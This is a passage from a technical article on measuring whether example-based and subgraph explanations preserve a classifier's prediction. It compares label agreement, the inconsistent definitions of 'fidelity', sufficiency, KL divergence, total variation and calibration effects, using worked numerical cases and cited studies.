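$$\cos(r_x, r_t)\cdot\cos(x, t),$$

where $t$ is the training example and $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. (For x, the class is the predicted one.) With two classes, the first factor is always 1 if the classes match and −1 if they don't. If no feature is ever negative, as with pixel brightness, the second factor can't be negative either, and an example from the wrong class can never beat one from the right class. MACEM enforces the class outright, while Grad-Cos builds in a strong preference for it.

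The subclass test removes most of that advantage. The researchers randomly merged the classes of each dataset into two, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as x. If cats and frogs are merged into one class, a frog passes the identical class test as an explanation for a cat but fails the subclass test. Grad-Cos fell to 0.753, and its first factor alone did about as well as chance. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, puts the chance level at $1/C$ for $C$ equally common classes. A random explainer would therefore pass the identical class test 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% with two.

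The identical class test differs from label agreement because it uses the training example's recorded label and never runs the model on that example. A picture labelled "cat" that the model classifies as a dog would therefore pass as an explanation for a "cat" prediction. Running the model on the training example as well fixes this and takes little extra compute. Hanawa and colleagues instead treat the identical class test as a test of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces people, because users who read "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" may stop trusting a model that is right.

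Later work shows that passing the identical class test can mean little. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, trained a model to tell dogs from fish. Influence functions and two other explainers returned the same few ambiguous training images for many different cases. An ambiguous image labeled "dog" would pass the test for every dog but give people almost no information about any particular one.

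Relative influence, a variant that penalises such images, mostly avoids them, and it also beats plain influence functions on Hanawa and colleagues' test. But it did worse than influence functions when Nematov and colleagues tested how well each found the examples that had taught a model a rule. They planted labelling rules in a set of text messages, for example by marking every French message as spam. For messages covered by a rule, 76% to 82% of the examples from influence functions also fell under the rule, compared with 20% to 30% of those from relative influence.

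### Subgraphs and the several meanings of "fidelity"

For graphs, researchers usually report label agreement under the name "fidelity", and the number often runs in the opposite direction. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a function in a popular software library for graph neural networks, feeds the explanatory subgraph to the model and computes

$$\text{fid}_- = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_{z_i}=\hat{y}_{x_i}\big),$$

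where $z_i$ is the subgraph and $x_i$ the whole graph. This is one minus the agreement rate, so an agreement rate of 0.85 becomes a fidelity− of 0.15, and the best possible score is 0. The companion score, fidelity+, applies the same formula to what remains of the graph after removing the subgraph. A high fidelity+ is good, because it means that the prediction depended on the removed part.

These formulas apply to what the library calls "model" explanations. For "phenomenon" explanations, the library uses the true label, as *GInX-Eval* does, so only the formulas for "model" explanations measure label agreement.

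The library takes its definitions of fidelity from *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating graph explainers, but other papers define the term differently. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2022) defines fidelity as the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same. Its counterfactual explanations are sets of edges whose removal is meant to change the prediction, so lower fidelity is better. The method scored 0.21, 0.07 and 0.39 on three synthetic datasets.

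They also tested GNNExplainer by deleting the edges it rated most important. When it selected a single edge, it got a fidelity of 0.90 on one dataset, meaning that 90% of predictions stayed the same after that edge was deleted. A reader used to agreement rates might misread this score as meaning that the edge alone was enough to preserve 90% of predictions.

The same experiment also produced a score as uninformative as MACEM's 100%. A baseline that deleted edges at random and kept the smallest deletion that changed the class reached a perfect fidelity of 0.00 on all three datasets. On the densest one, it deleted about 503 edges on average, compared with 2.4 for CF-GNNExplainer.

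In a paper from February 2026, the plus and minus signs appear to have changed places. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the formula for the subgraph alone under the name Fidelity-Plus and the formula for the rest of the graph under Fidelity-Minus. This may be a slip, since the introductory sentence in the same appendix describes fidelity+ in the usual way, and their main results use a different measure. But they go on to quote GraphFramEx's combined score, which depends on the original signs. With equal weights it is

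$$\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{fid}_+}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{fid}_-}}.$$

Suppose the subgraph alone preserves the class in 90% of cases, and removing it changes the class in 80%. Under GraphFramEx's definitions, fidelity+ is 0.80, fidelity− is 0.10, and the combined score is 0.85. If the + and − labels are swapped, the combined score falls to 0.13 for the same explanations.

"Fidelity" may not measure whether the predicted class stays the same. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity− as the change in the predicted class's probability and mentions the class-based version only in a footnote. It lists a separate measure that compares predicted classes, the probability of sufficiency from Tan and colleagues.

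| Source and name | Input to the model | What the number measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Geometric and GraphFramEx, fidelity− | the explanation alone | share of classes that change | low |
| PyTorch Geometric and GraphFramEx, fidelity+ | the graph without the explanation | share of classes that change | high |
| Lucic and colleagues, fidelity | the graph without the explanation | share of classes that stay the same | low |
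| Zhang and colleagues, Fidelity-Plus | the explanation alone | share of classes that change | low |
| Zhang and colleagues, Fidelity-Minus | the graph without the explanation | share of classes that change | high |
| Azzolin and colleagues, fidelity− | the explanation alone | change in probability | low |

Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing how the tester alters the input can move a score of this kind across its full range. They conclude that a bank that certifies its own explanations should have to disclose how it computed the score, because it could otherwise choose a method that gives a favorable one.

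### Lost confidence and small flips

Label agreement, whatever a paper calls it, reduces each output to a single class. In case A, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.51, barely above one half, but the explanation still passes because the class stays the same. In case B, a shift of only 0.02 changes the class, so the explanation fails. A measure of how far the output moved would rank the explanation in case B higher. If a model has many cases with small margins, flips like the one in case B can lower the agreement rate even though the explanations hardly change the output.

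A good reply to this complaint is that people have to live with the decision, not the probability. Suppose the first class is "refuse". An applicant whom the model refuses at 0.51 gets the same letter as one it refuses at 0.99. If the bank tells an applicant that it would still have refused her with less card debt, the statement is true in case A. It is false in case B, however small the shift in probability, because the applicant described by z would have got the loan. The predicted class is therefore the right thing to compare when the claim is about what the bank would have decided.

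The reply is weaker if the explanation is supposed to show why the model refused her. In case A, the features that the bank shows her are only just enough for a refusal. Something among the omitted features pushed the probability close to 1, and she doesn't learn what it was. The probability can also have consequences beyond the refusal, for instance if the bank uses it to set interest rates or sends borderline applications to an employee. The bank could also change its cut-off. If it refused only applicants above 0.6, it would still refuse x in case A but would approve z, so the explanation would become false without any change to the model.

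## Measuring similarity with a loss

A loss can take account of the probabilities that label agreement discards. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a measure of this kind for explanations that consist of examples. Suppose the model predicts the class $\hat{y}_x$ for the explained input, and the explanation offers the examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$. Non-representativeness is the average loss between that prediction and the model's outputs on the examples:

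$$\text{NR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\hat{y}_x,\,f(z_i)\big).$$

The tester chooses the loss $\ell$, and a lower score is better.

The simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 when the two predicted classes match and 1 when they differ. In that case

$$\text{NR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_{z_i}=\hat{y}_x\big)\Big]=1-\text{agreement rate}.$$

If the model puts five of six examples in x's class, the agreement rate is 0.83 and the non-representativeness is 0.17. With a loss that uses probabilities, the non-representativeness also depends on the model's confidence in its prediction for each example.

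### Prototypes for rotated digits

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned to different angles. They trained a convolutional network, a standard kind of image classifier, to 92% accuracy and used three methods to choose six prototypes for each of the ten digits. K-medoids groups the images into clusters and returns the most central image of each. MMD searches for examples whose distribution resembles that of the data, and ProtoDash does much the same but also gives each example a weight. The researchers also measured diversity, the sum of the distances between the examples divided by twice their number.

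| Measure | K-medoids | MMD | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-representativeness | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 8.81 | 9.59 | 11.01 |

The most representative prototypes were also the least varied. The K-medoids prototypes for the digit 4 suggest that a 4 needs an open top and a thin stroke, but one of the MMD prototypes has a closed top. ProtoDash's prototypes suggest that the network may mistake some 7s for 2s and some 4s for 5s. This is useful to a developer looking for errors, but an image that the network classifies as a 5 is false as a factual explanation of the prediction "4".

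Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not say which loss they used for these scores. They mention cross-entropy, a common loss that uses probabilities, only as an example when discussing feature attributions. The meaning of ProtoDash's 0.70 depends heavily on the loss. Under zero-one loss, the network would have put 70% of the prototypes in the wrong class. Under cross-entropy, the network could have given the right class a probability of about 0.50 for every prototype.

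The researchers probably didn't use zero-one loss. With 60 prototypes, its average would be a multiple of 1/60. Two mismatches would round to 0.03 and three would give 0.05, so the average could not be 0.04. Unless the researchers averaged over several runs, they must have used a loss that can take values other than 0 and 1.

### Losses on the predicted class

Cross-entropy on the predicted class is

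$$-\ln f_{\hat{y}_x}(z),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that z receives for the class predicted for x. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It has no upper limit. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, so the software for computing it is usually at hand.

The formula does not include the model's confidence in x. In case B, the output moves only from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), yet the loss is 0.713, the highest of the four cases. An exact copy of x would have a loss of 0.673, so nearly all of the loss comes from the model's uncertainty about x.

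Case C shows the opposite error. The loss is only 0.010, even though the output moves from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.99, 0.01). An exact copy of x would score 0.511, so by this measure z is a better explanation than x itself. The hinge loss in Dhurandhar and colleagues' search stops falling once x's class has a small lead, but cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in that class grows. An explainer that minimised cross-entropy would therefore tend to return inputs more typical of the class than the case it was supposed to explain.

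Subtracting the two probabilities brings x back into the comparison. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, call the result sufficiency:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f_{\hat{y}_x}(x)-f_{\hat{y}_x}(z).$$

In the datasets, people have marked the passages that support each answer, known as rationales. To score a model's own rationale, the tester deletes all the words outside it and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. A lower score is better, which is confusing given the measure's name. If the model predicts the more probable of two classes, that class starts with a probability of at least 0.5, so the drop can range from −0.5 to 1. With more classes, the lower end moves towards −1.

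Many explainers score every word instead of selecting a passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the drops. They did the same with random scores for comparison. The table shows their results on six of the datasets for attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
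|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

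How good a score is depends on the dataset. A drop of 0.12 would be much better than random on movie reviews but no better than random on FEVER. On e-SNLI, attention did worse than random.

Negative scores are harder to interpret. On BoolQ, the model gave its predicted answer a probability 0.154 higher, on average, when it saw only LIME's top words than when it saw the whole passage. LIME looks for words that push the model towards its answer, so the increase probably came from leaving out words that pushed the other way. If lower is always better, this score of −0.154 is better than 0. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats lower scores as better, so an explanation that raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.99 ranks above one that leaves it at 0.60. That ordering makes sense if the explanation is only meant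 to contain enough support for the class, but not if it is meant to reproduce the model's output.

Since z lacks only the words outside the rationale, the drop measures what those words contributed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reaches this conclusion from experiments. Models could not identify the words in a rationale more easily when its sufficiency score was good, and a good score did not predict that the rationale would help a model classify better.

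Cross-entropy on the predicted class and the probability drop both depend only on the predicted class's probability, so neither changes when probability shifts between the other classes. In case D, the output moves from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). The drop is 0, and the cross-entropy is 0.357, the same as for an exact copy of x. If the three classes were "healthy", "mild disease" and "severe disease", the probability of severe disease would have risen fivefold without affecting either score.

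### Comparing all the class probabilities

A distribution distance catches that change because it compares the whole output. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(x\,\|\,z)=\sum_{c} f_c(x)\,\ln\frac{f_c(x)}{f_c(z)}.$$

It is 0 when the two outputs are identical and has no upper limit. The table lists its value for the four cases, along with the losses above and the other distances discussed below.

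| Measure | Range | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy on the predicted class | 0 to ∞ | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| Probability drop (sufficiency) | −1 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.39 | 0 |
| KL divergence from x to z | 0 to ∞ | 0.618 | 0.001 | 1.175 | 0.322 |
| Symmetric KL divergence | 0 to ∞ | 2.186 | 0.002 | 1.634 | 0.644 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
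| Squared Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 0.219 | 0.0002 | 0.166 | 0.076 |
| 1 − exp(−KL) | 0 to 1 | 0.461 | 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.275 |

Every distance is lowest for case B and reflects the change in case D. The distances differ on whether A or C is worse because KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. With x first, the penalty is large when a class has substantial probability under x but almost none under z. In case C, the second class falls from 0.40 to 0.01, which contributes 1.476 to the divergence, while the first class contributes −0.300. With z first, the penalty is large when a class has almost no probability under x but substantial probability under z, as in case A, where the second class rises from 0.01 to 0.49. This reversed divergence is 1.569 for A and 0.459 for C. A KL score is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states the order.

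Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, avoid the choice by adding the two directions:

$$D(x\,\|\,z)+D(z\,\|\,x).$$

They negate the loss, so that a larger value is better, and use the result to score explanatory subgraphs. They also tested whether people care how well a subgraph reproduces the model's output. Ten participants were shown predictions for five research papers in Cora, a citation network with seven subject classes. For each paper, they saw one subgraph that reproduced the output well and one that didn't, with the class probabilities drawn as bar charts. Participants were much more willing to accept the subgraphs that reproduced it well. But they were asked whether they would accept the subgraph's probabilities in place of the full graph's, with the charts in front of them, so the study doesn't show that people would notice a poor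 match from the subgraph alone.

The sum of the two directions can still be infinite when a probability is exactly 0, and decision trees often output such probabilities. If the output is (0.90, 0.10) on x and (1, 0) on z, then $D(x\,\|\,z)$ is infinite, although each probability has changed by only 0.10. Programmers commonly replace the zero with a tiny number, but the score then depends on the number they choose. With $10^{-6}$ the divergence is about 1.06, and with $10^{-12}$ it is about 2.44.

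Total variation has no such trouble. It is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|f_c(x)-f_c(z)\big|,$$

and gives 0.10 in the decision-tree example. It is the amount of probability that has moved from some classes to others. With two classes it equals the size of the probability drop, without the sign. It is easy to explain, but it treats a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 like a fall from 0.01 to 0, even though the second fall makes a rare outcome look impossible.

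The squared Hellinger distance is a compromise between the two:

$$H^2=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sqrt{f_c(x)}-\sqrt{f_c(z)}\Big)^2.$$

The square roots give changes in probabilities near zero more weight than total variation does, but the result never exceeds 1. For the decision tree, it is 0.05. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this measure to compare a complex model's class probabilities with those of simple models that imitate it, and describes the measure as a more numerically stable replacement for KL divergence. The same calculation compares the outputs for x and z.

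It is also possible to keep KL divergence and squeeze it into a fixed range. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) defines an unfaithfulness score for subgraphs as

$$1-e^{-D},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two outputs. Identical outputs get 0, and an infinite divergence gets 1. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, use the score to test explanations of how simulated robots influence one another. The cost is a loss of detail among poor explanations, since divergences of 3 and 6 become 0.950 and 0.998.

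### A perfect match that doesn't score zero

Cross-entropy can also compare whole outputs, if the tester uses all of x's probabilities as the target instead of its predicted class alone. The formula splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{c} f_c(x)\ln f_c(z)=\underbrace{-\sum_{c} f_c(x)\ln f_c(x)}_{\text{entropy of the output on }x}+\;D(x\,\|\,z).$$

Cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the model's output for x plus the KL divergence between that output and the output for the explanation. The explanation can only affect the divergence. Entropy measures how uncertain an output is, and it is above zero unless one class has all the probability. For x in case B, the entropy is 0.693, so even an exact copy of x would have a loss of 0.693.

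Results in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) show the effect on hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. The researchers scored five explainers with several measures on the same cases. One test set, H-RandHouse, was an artificial hypergraph with small house-shaped patterns attached to a random base.

| Explainer | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Difference |
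|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.14 | 1.68 | 0.54 |
| HyperEX | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.69 | 1.23 | 0.54 |
| SHypX (their own method) | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

SHypX reproduces the model's output almost perfectly by KL divergence, but its cross-entropy of 0.59 could look mediocre on its own. The gap between the two scores is the entropy of the model's output. On H-CommHouse, another of the artificial hypergraphs, the gap is only about 0.16 because the model was more certain there. The gap doesn't affect rankings of explanations for the same cases, but it makes cross-entropy scores hard to compare across models or datasets. Subtracting the entropy solves this.

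The constant gap in the table suggests that Su and colleagues' code used the original output as the first argument, although their printed formulas put the explanation's output first. In the printed order, the gap would be the entropy of the model's output on the explanation, which should vary from one explainer to the next.

### Averaging over many cases

Testers usually report an average over many cases, which can hide large changes when scores can be positive or negative. The probability drop is 0.48 in case A and −0.39 in case C. The average is 0.045, which looks like near-perfect preservation even though both outputs changed substantially. ERASER's near-zero averages could come from small changes or from large ones that cancel out.

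Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, prevent this by counting every rise in probability as zero. They also reverse the scale, so that 1 is the best score:

$$\text{sufficiency}=1-\max\big(0,\;f_{\hat{y}_x}(x)-f_{\hat{y}_x}(z)\big).$$

Carton and colleagues suggest that a score should not go above 1, however good the rationale, and they saw similar trends with and without this cap. Kailas and colleagues instead take the absolute difference between the two outputs before averaging over time steps and trials. For A and C together, the average drop is 0.24 with Carton and colleagues' rule and 0.435 with absolute values. Carton and colleagues' rule suits the claim that the kept features are enough for the class, because extra confidence doesn't weaken that claim, while absolute values suit the claim that the output stays the same.

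Absolute values also work for models that predict a number, such as a price, where there is no class to compare. Su and colleagues suggest squared error for these models. A signed drop is awkward because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, it requires first deciding which direction counts in the explanation's favour.

If a loss is unbounded, a single case can also dominate the average. Suppose that 99 explanations each have a cross-entropy of 0.01 and one more leaves the predicted class with a probability of 0.000001. That last explanation has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average from 0.01 to about 0.15. The average would be about the same if all 100 explanations left the predicted class with a probability of 0.86. Total variation can't exceed 1, so a single case out of 100 can add at most 0.01 to the average.

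This probably explains a reversal in Su and colleagues' results on H-TreeCycle, another artificial hypergraph. By total variation, the three best explainers after SHypX were Gradient (0.28), Attention (0.31) and HyperEX (0.40). By KL divergence, their order was reversed, with HyperEX at 0.64, Attention at 0.91 and Gradient at 1.21. HyperEX's explanations were nearly empty, with an average size of 0.0. An empty input may produce moderately uncertain predictions in every case, whereas Gradient's fragments seem to work well in most cases and very badly in a few. KL divergence penalizes those few so heavily that the nearly empty explanations score better.

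Mapping the divergence to a fixed range can also change which explainer ranks higher. Suppose one explainer has divergences of 0 and 6 on two cases, and another has 1 on both. Their average divergences are 3 and 1, so the second looks better. After the transformation $1-e^{-D}$, the averages are 0.50 and 0.63, so the first looks better. The transformation preserves the order of divergences on any single case, so the reversal comes from averaging.

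### When the probabilities are unreliable

All these measures except zero-one loss depend on the exact probabilities, and a model can predict the right class with a badly wrong probability. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a class probability 0.8 should belong to that class. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) audits decision models using this error and sufficiency, among other measures.

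Two models that always predict the same class can get very different losses for the same explanation if their calibration differs. *Temperature scaling*, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides a classifier's raw scores (its logits) by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With $T=2$, the outputs in case C change from (0.60, 0.40) and (0.99, 0.01) to about (0.55, 0.45) and (0.91, 0.09). The order of the classes stays the same for every input, so label agreement under the highest-probability rule can't change. But KL divergence falls from 1.175 to 0.440, and cross-entropy on the predicted class rises from 0.010 to 0.096.

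Confidence near the maximum can distort comparisons between models even more. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes detectors for fake images, the best of which give nearly every fake a probability close to 1, so their scores have little room to change when parts of an image are removed. An initial analysis based on these scores ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure. The researchers therefore compared ranks instead of probabilities. They divided each image into 64 patches and checked whether the patches that the explanation rated highest were the ones whose removal changed the output most. This tests a ranking of importance but gives little evidence of whether a fixed set of patches is sufficient.

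A model that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs may be poorly calibrated on z. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration on inputs with some features replaced, as they would be in a filled-in explanation. The table shows the largest KL-divergence-based calibration error across different amounts of replacement, where lower is better.

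| Model and fill-in | Original model | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs, zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, photographs, zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Vision transformer, photographs, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Small neural network, credit data, mean values | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |

Ordinary temperature scaling fits $T$ on unaltered inputs, and it made calibration worse in three of these four rows. The choice of fill-in also had a large effect. For the vision transformer, the error with zeros was about seven times the error with blurring. On tabular data, calibration tended to get worse as more features were replaced, which is a problem for small factual explanations because they replace most features. But ResNet50 was worst when only a few pixels were missing, so a tester can't assume the same pattern for every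 model.

ReCalX, which Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each range of replacement. They took 200 validation examples, made 10 altered copies of each at every level, and chose the temperature that gave the lowest cross-entropy on the true labels. The method needs those labels but not access to the model's inner workings, because the logarithms of the class probabilities can be used in place of the logits. ReCalX improved the explanations in their tests. On a dataset of electricity prices, for example, removing the three features that the recalibrated explanations ranked highest and retraining the model raised its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original explanations. Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on importance scores, not on factual explanations.

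For a factual explanation, this method would give x and z different temperatures, because x is intact and z may have 90% of its features replaced. Suppose the original model outputs (0.90, 0.10) on both, so the explanation preserves the output exactly. With a temperature of 1 for x and 2 for z, the output on z becomes (0.75, 0.25), and the predicted class's probability drops by 0.15. This may be a sensible correction when measuring how much evidence the kept features provide, since the model had no good reason to be 90% sure about z. But the original probabilities are the right ones to compare if the question is what the deployed model does with z.

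Recalibration can change the predicted class under a tuned cut-off. If the cut-off for the positive class is 0.3, an input with a probability of 0.25 is classified as negative. Recalibrating with $T=2$ raises the probability to 0.37, so the predicted class becomes positive unless the tester also moves the cut-off.

Differences in confidence also make it risky to compare explanations across models. Carton and colleagues scored rationales written by people on six text datasets. On five of them, the rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa, their most accurate model on every dataset, than with logistic regression or a random forest. The rationales were the same, so the difference came from the models. One possible reason is that a confident model's predicted probability starts higher and can fall further.

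They propose to adjust for this with a blank explanation, which removes every word. If $S_z$ is the sufficiency of the real explanation on their reversed scale and $S_0$ is that of the blank one, the normalised score is

$$\frac{S_z-S_0}{1-S_0},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives the predicted class 0.90 on x and 0.80 on z, so that $S_z$ is 0.90. If it gives the class 0.10 on a blank input, the normalised score is 0.875. If it already gives the class 0.70 on a blank input, the score is only 0.50, because the explanation recovers just half of what the blank input loses.

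This adjustment made a clear difference for a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty comment, so rationales for that class scored well even when they contained almost nothing. Normalisation showed that they were barely more informative than a blank input. But the normalised score still depends on calibration because, as Carton and colleagues note, the blank score reflects how well the model's probabilities are calibrated. And if the model is at least as confident about a blank input as about x, the denominator is zero and the normalised score is undefined.

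## When the two checks disagree

The two checks can disagree, as in cases A and B, but the result of one still bounds the possible results of the other. How tight the bounds are depends on x's margin, the loss and the number of classes. Unless a cut-off is mentioned, the bounds below assume that the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

### How far the output can move before the class changes

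Suppose the total variation between the outputs on x and z is $t$. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves between classes, so no class can gain or lose more than $t$. In the worst case, x's class loses $t$ and its closest rival gains $t$, which shrinks the margin from $m$ to $m-2t$. The class therefore has to stay the same if

$$t < \frac{m}{2}.$$

No looser limit would work for every z, because moving exactly $m/2$ from the top class to the runner-up produces a tie.

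A similar limit for KL divergence follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

$$\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, in either order, computed with natural logarithms (that is, in nats). If $D < m^2/2$, total variation is below $m/2$ and the class can't change.

| Output on x | Margin | Class is safe if total variation is below | Class is safe if KL is below |
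|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

The second margin is 20 times smaller, so its limit on total variation is 20 times lower and its limit on KL divergence is 400 times lower. A KL divergence as small as 0.01 guarantees the same class for the first x but not for the second, where going from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.45, 0.55) flips the class at a divergence of just under 0.01.

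Pinsker's limit is slightly lower than the exact value when the margin is large. For the output (0.90, 0.10), a tie requires a divergence of at least 0.368 when x's output is the first argument. At a margin of 0.04, the exact value and Pinsker's limit are almost identical.

With two classes and a tuned cut-off, $m/2$ gives way to the distance between the positive class's probability and the cut-off.

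The loss can exceed its limit without the class changing, because the probability may have moved towards x's class, as in case C. An unchanged class puts only a loose bound on total variation. With $K$ classes, the top class has a probability of at least $1/K$. If x and z share a top class, their outputs overlap by at least $1/K$, so total variation is at most $1-1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. KL divergence has no upper bound even when the class is unchanged. For example, (0.51, 0.49) and (1, 0) have the same predicted class, but the divergence from the first to the second is infinite.

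### A loss of ln 2

Cross-entropy on the predicted class has a simpler limit of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. If the loss is below this limit, z gives the class predicted for x a probability above one half, so no other class can match it and the labels agree. The limit doesn't depend on x's margin, because this loss doesn't use x's probabilities.

In the other direction, with $K$ classes, label agreement guarantees only that the class predicted for x has a probability of at least $1/K$ on z, so the loss is at most $\ln K$. This bound is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. If the loss is between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$, the labels may or may not agree. For example, if the first class is the one predicted for x, the outputs (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) on z both have a loss of 0.916, but only the first output passes the label check.

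The upper limit also helps find counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei, 2026) describes a search for small deletions from a hypergraph that change a node's predicted class. Once the loss on the original class exceeds $\ln K$, that class has a probability below $1/K$, so another class must be more probable. The step size of the search is chosen so that the loss should end up near $\ln K + 0.1$. With seven classes this is about 2.05, which gives the original class a probability of about 0.13, just under one seventh.

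With two classes, $\ln K = \ln 2$, so the undecided region disappears. Label agreement is then the same as thresholding the loss at $\ln 2$. z passes if its loss is below $\ln 2$, fails if it is above, and ties if it is equal. Both checks depend only on the probability that z receives for x's class, and label agreement records only which side of 0.5 that probability falls on.

If the cut-off for predicting the positive class is tuned away from 0.5, the loss threshold for keeping the same label differs between the two classes. For example, if the model predicts the positive class when its probability is above 0.3, a case predicted positive keeps its label as long as the loss is below $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. A case predicted negative keeps its label only if the loss is at most $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36. An average loss over both kinds of case therefore can't be compared with a single threshold.

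Under the highest-probability rule, the limit carries over to averages. Every disagreement has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, and no case has a negative loss. If a share $r$ of the cases disagree, the mean loss must be at least $r\ln 2$, so

$$r \le \frac{\text{mean loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

With a mean loss of 0.07, therefore, at most about 10% of the explanations changed the class. The bound holds for any number of classes, but it is often far above the true rate, and it is useless once the mean loss reaches 0.693. The same argument works for total variation if every x has a margin of at least $m$. Each disagreement then has a total variation of at least $m/2$, so the disagreement rate is at most twice the mean total variation divided by $m$. A mean total variation of 0.05 limits disagreements to 12.5% when all margins are at least 0.80, but gives no limit when margins can be as small as 0.04.

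### How the better explainer can come out worse

Under these bounds, the two checks can rank explainers in opposite orders. Suppose two explainers explain the same ten decisions of a two-class model. With Explainer 1, the model gives x's class a probability of 0.55 on every z. With Explainer 2, it gives that class a probability of 0.99 on nine of the z's and 0.30 on the other.

| Measure | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 |
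|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 100% | 90% |
| Mean cross-entropy on the predicted class | 0.598 | 0.129 |
| Mean total variation, if x's class had 0.95 on every x | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Mean total variation, if x's class had 0.56 on every x | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Explainer 1 has higher label agreement, but Explainer 2 has a much lower mean loss. Even if Explainer 2 failed four of the ten cases, giving the model's original label a probability of 0.30 in each, its mean loss would still be lower, at 0.488. The mean-loss bound holds for both explainers but is loose. It allows a disagreement rate of up to 86% for Explainer 1, whose true rate is zero.

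The last two rows show that the ranking by total variation depends on how confident the model was about each x. If it was 95% confident, Explainer 1 loses most of that confidence, and total variation ranks the explainers the same way as the loss. If it was only 56% confident, Explainer 1 reproduces its output almost exactly, while Explainer 2 usually returns inputs that the model classifies far more confidently than x. Total variation then gives the same ranking as label agreement. Cross-entropy on the predicted class ignores the model's confidence on x, so a conflict between it and label agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the output moved.

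### Scoring the same explanations both ways

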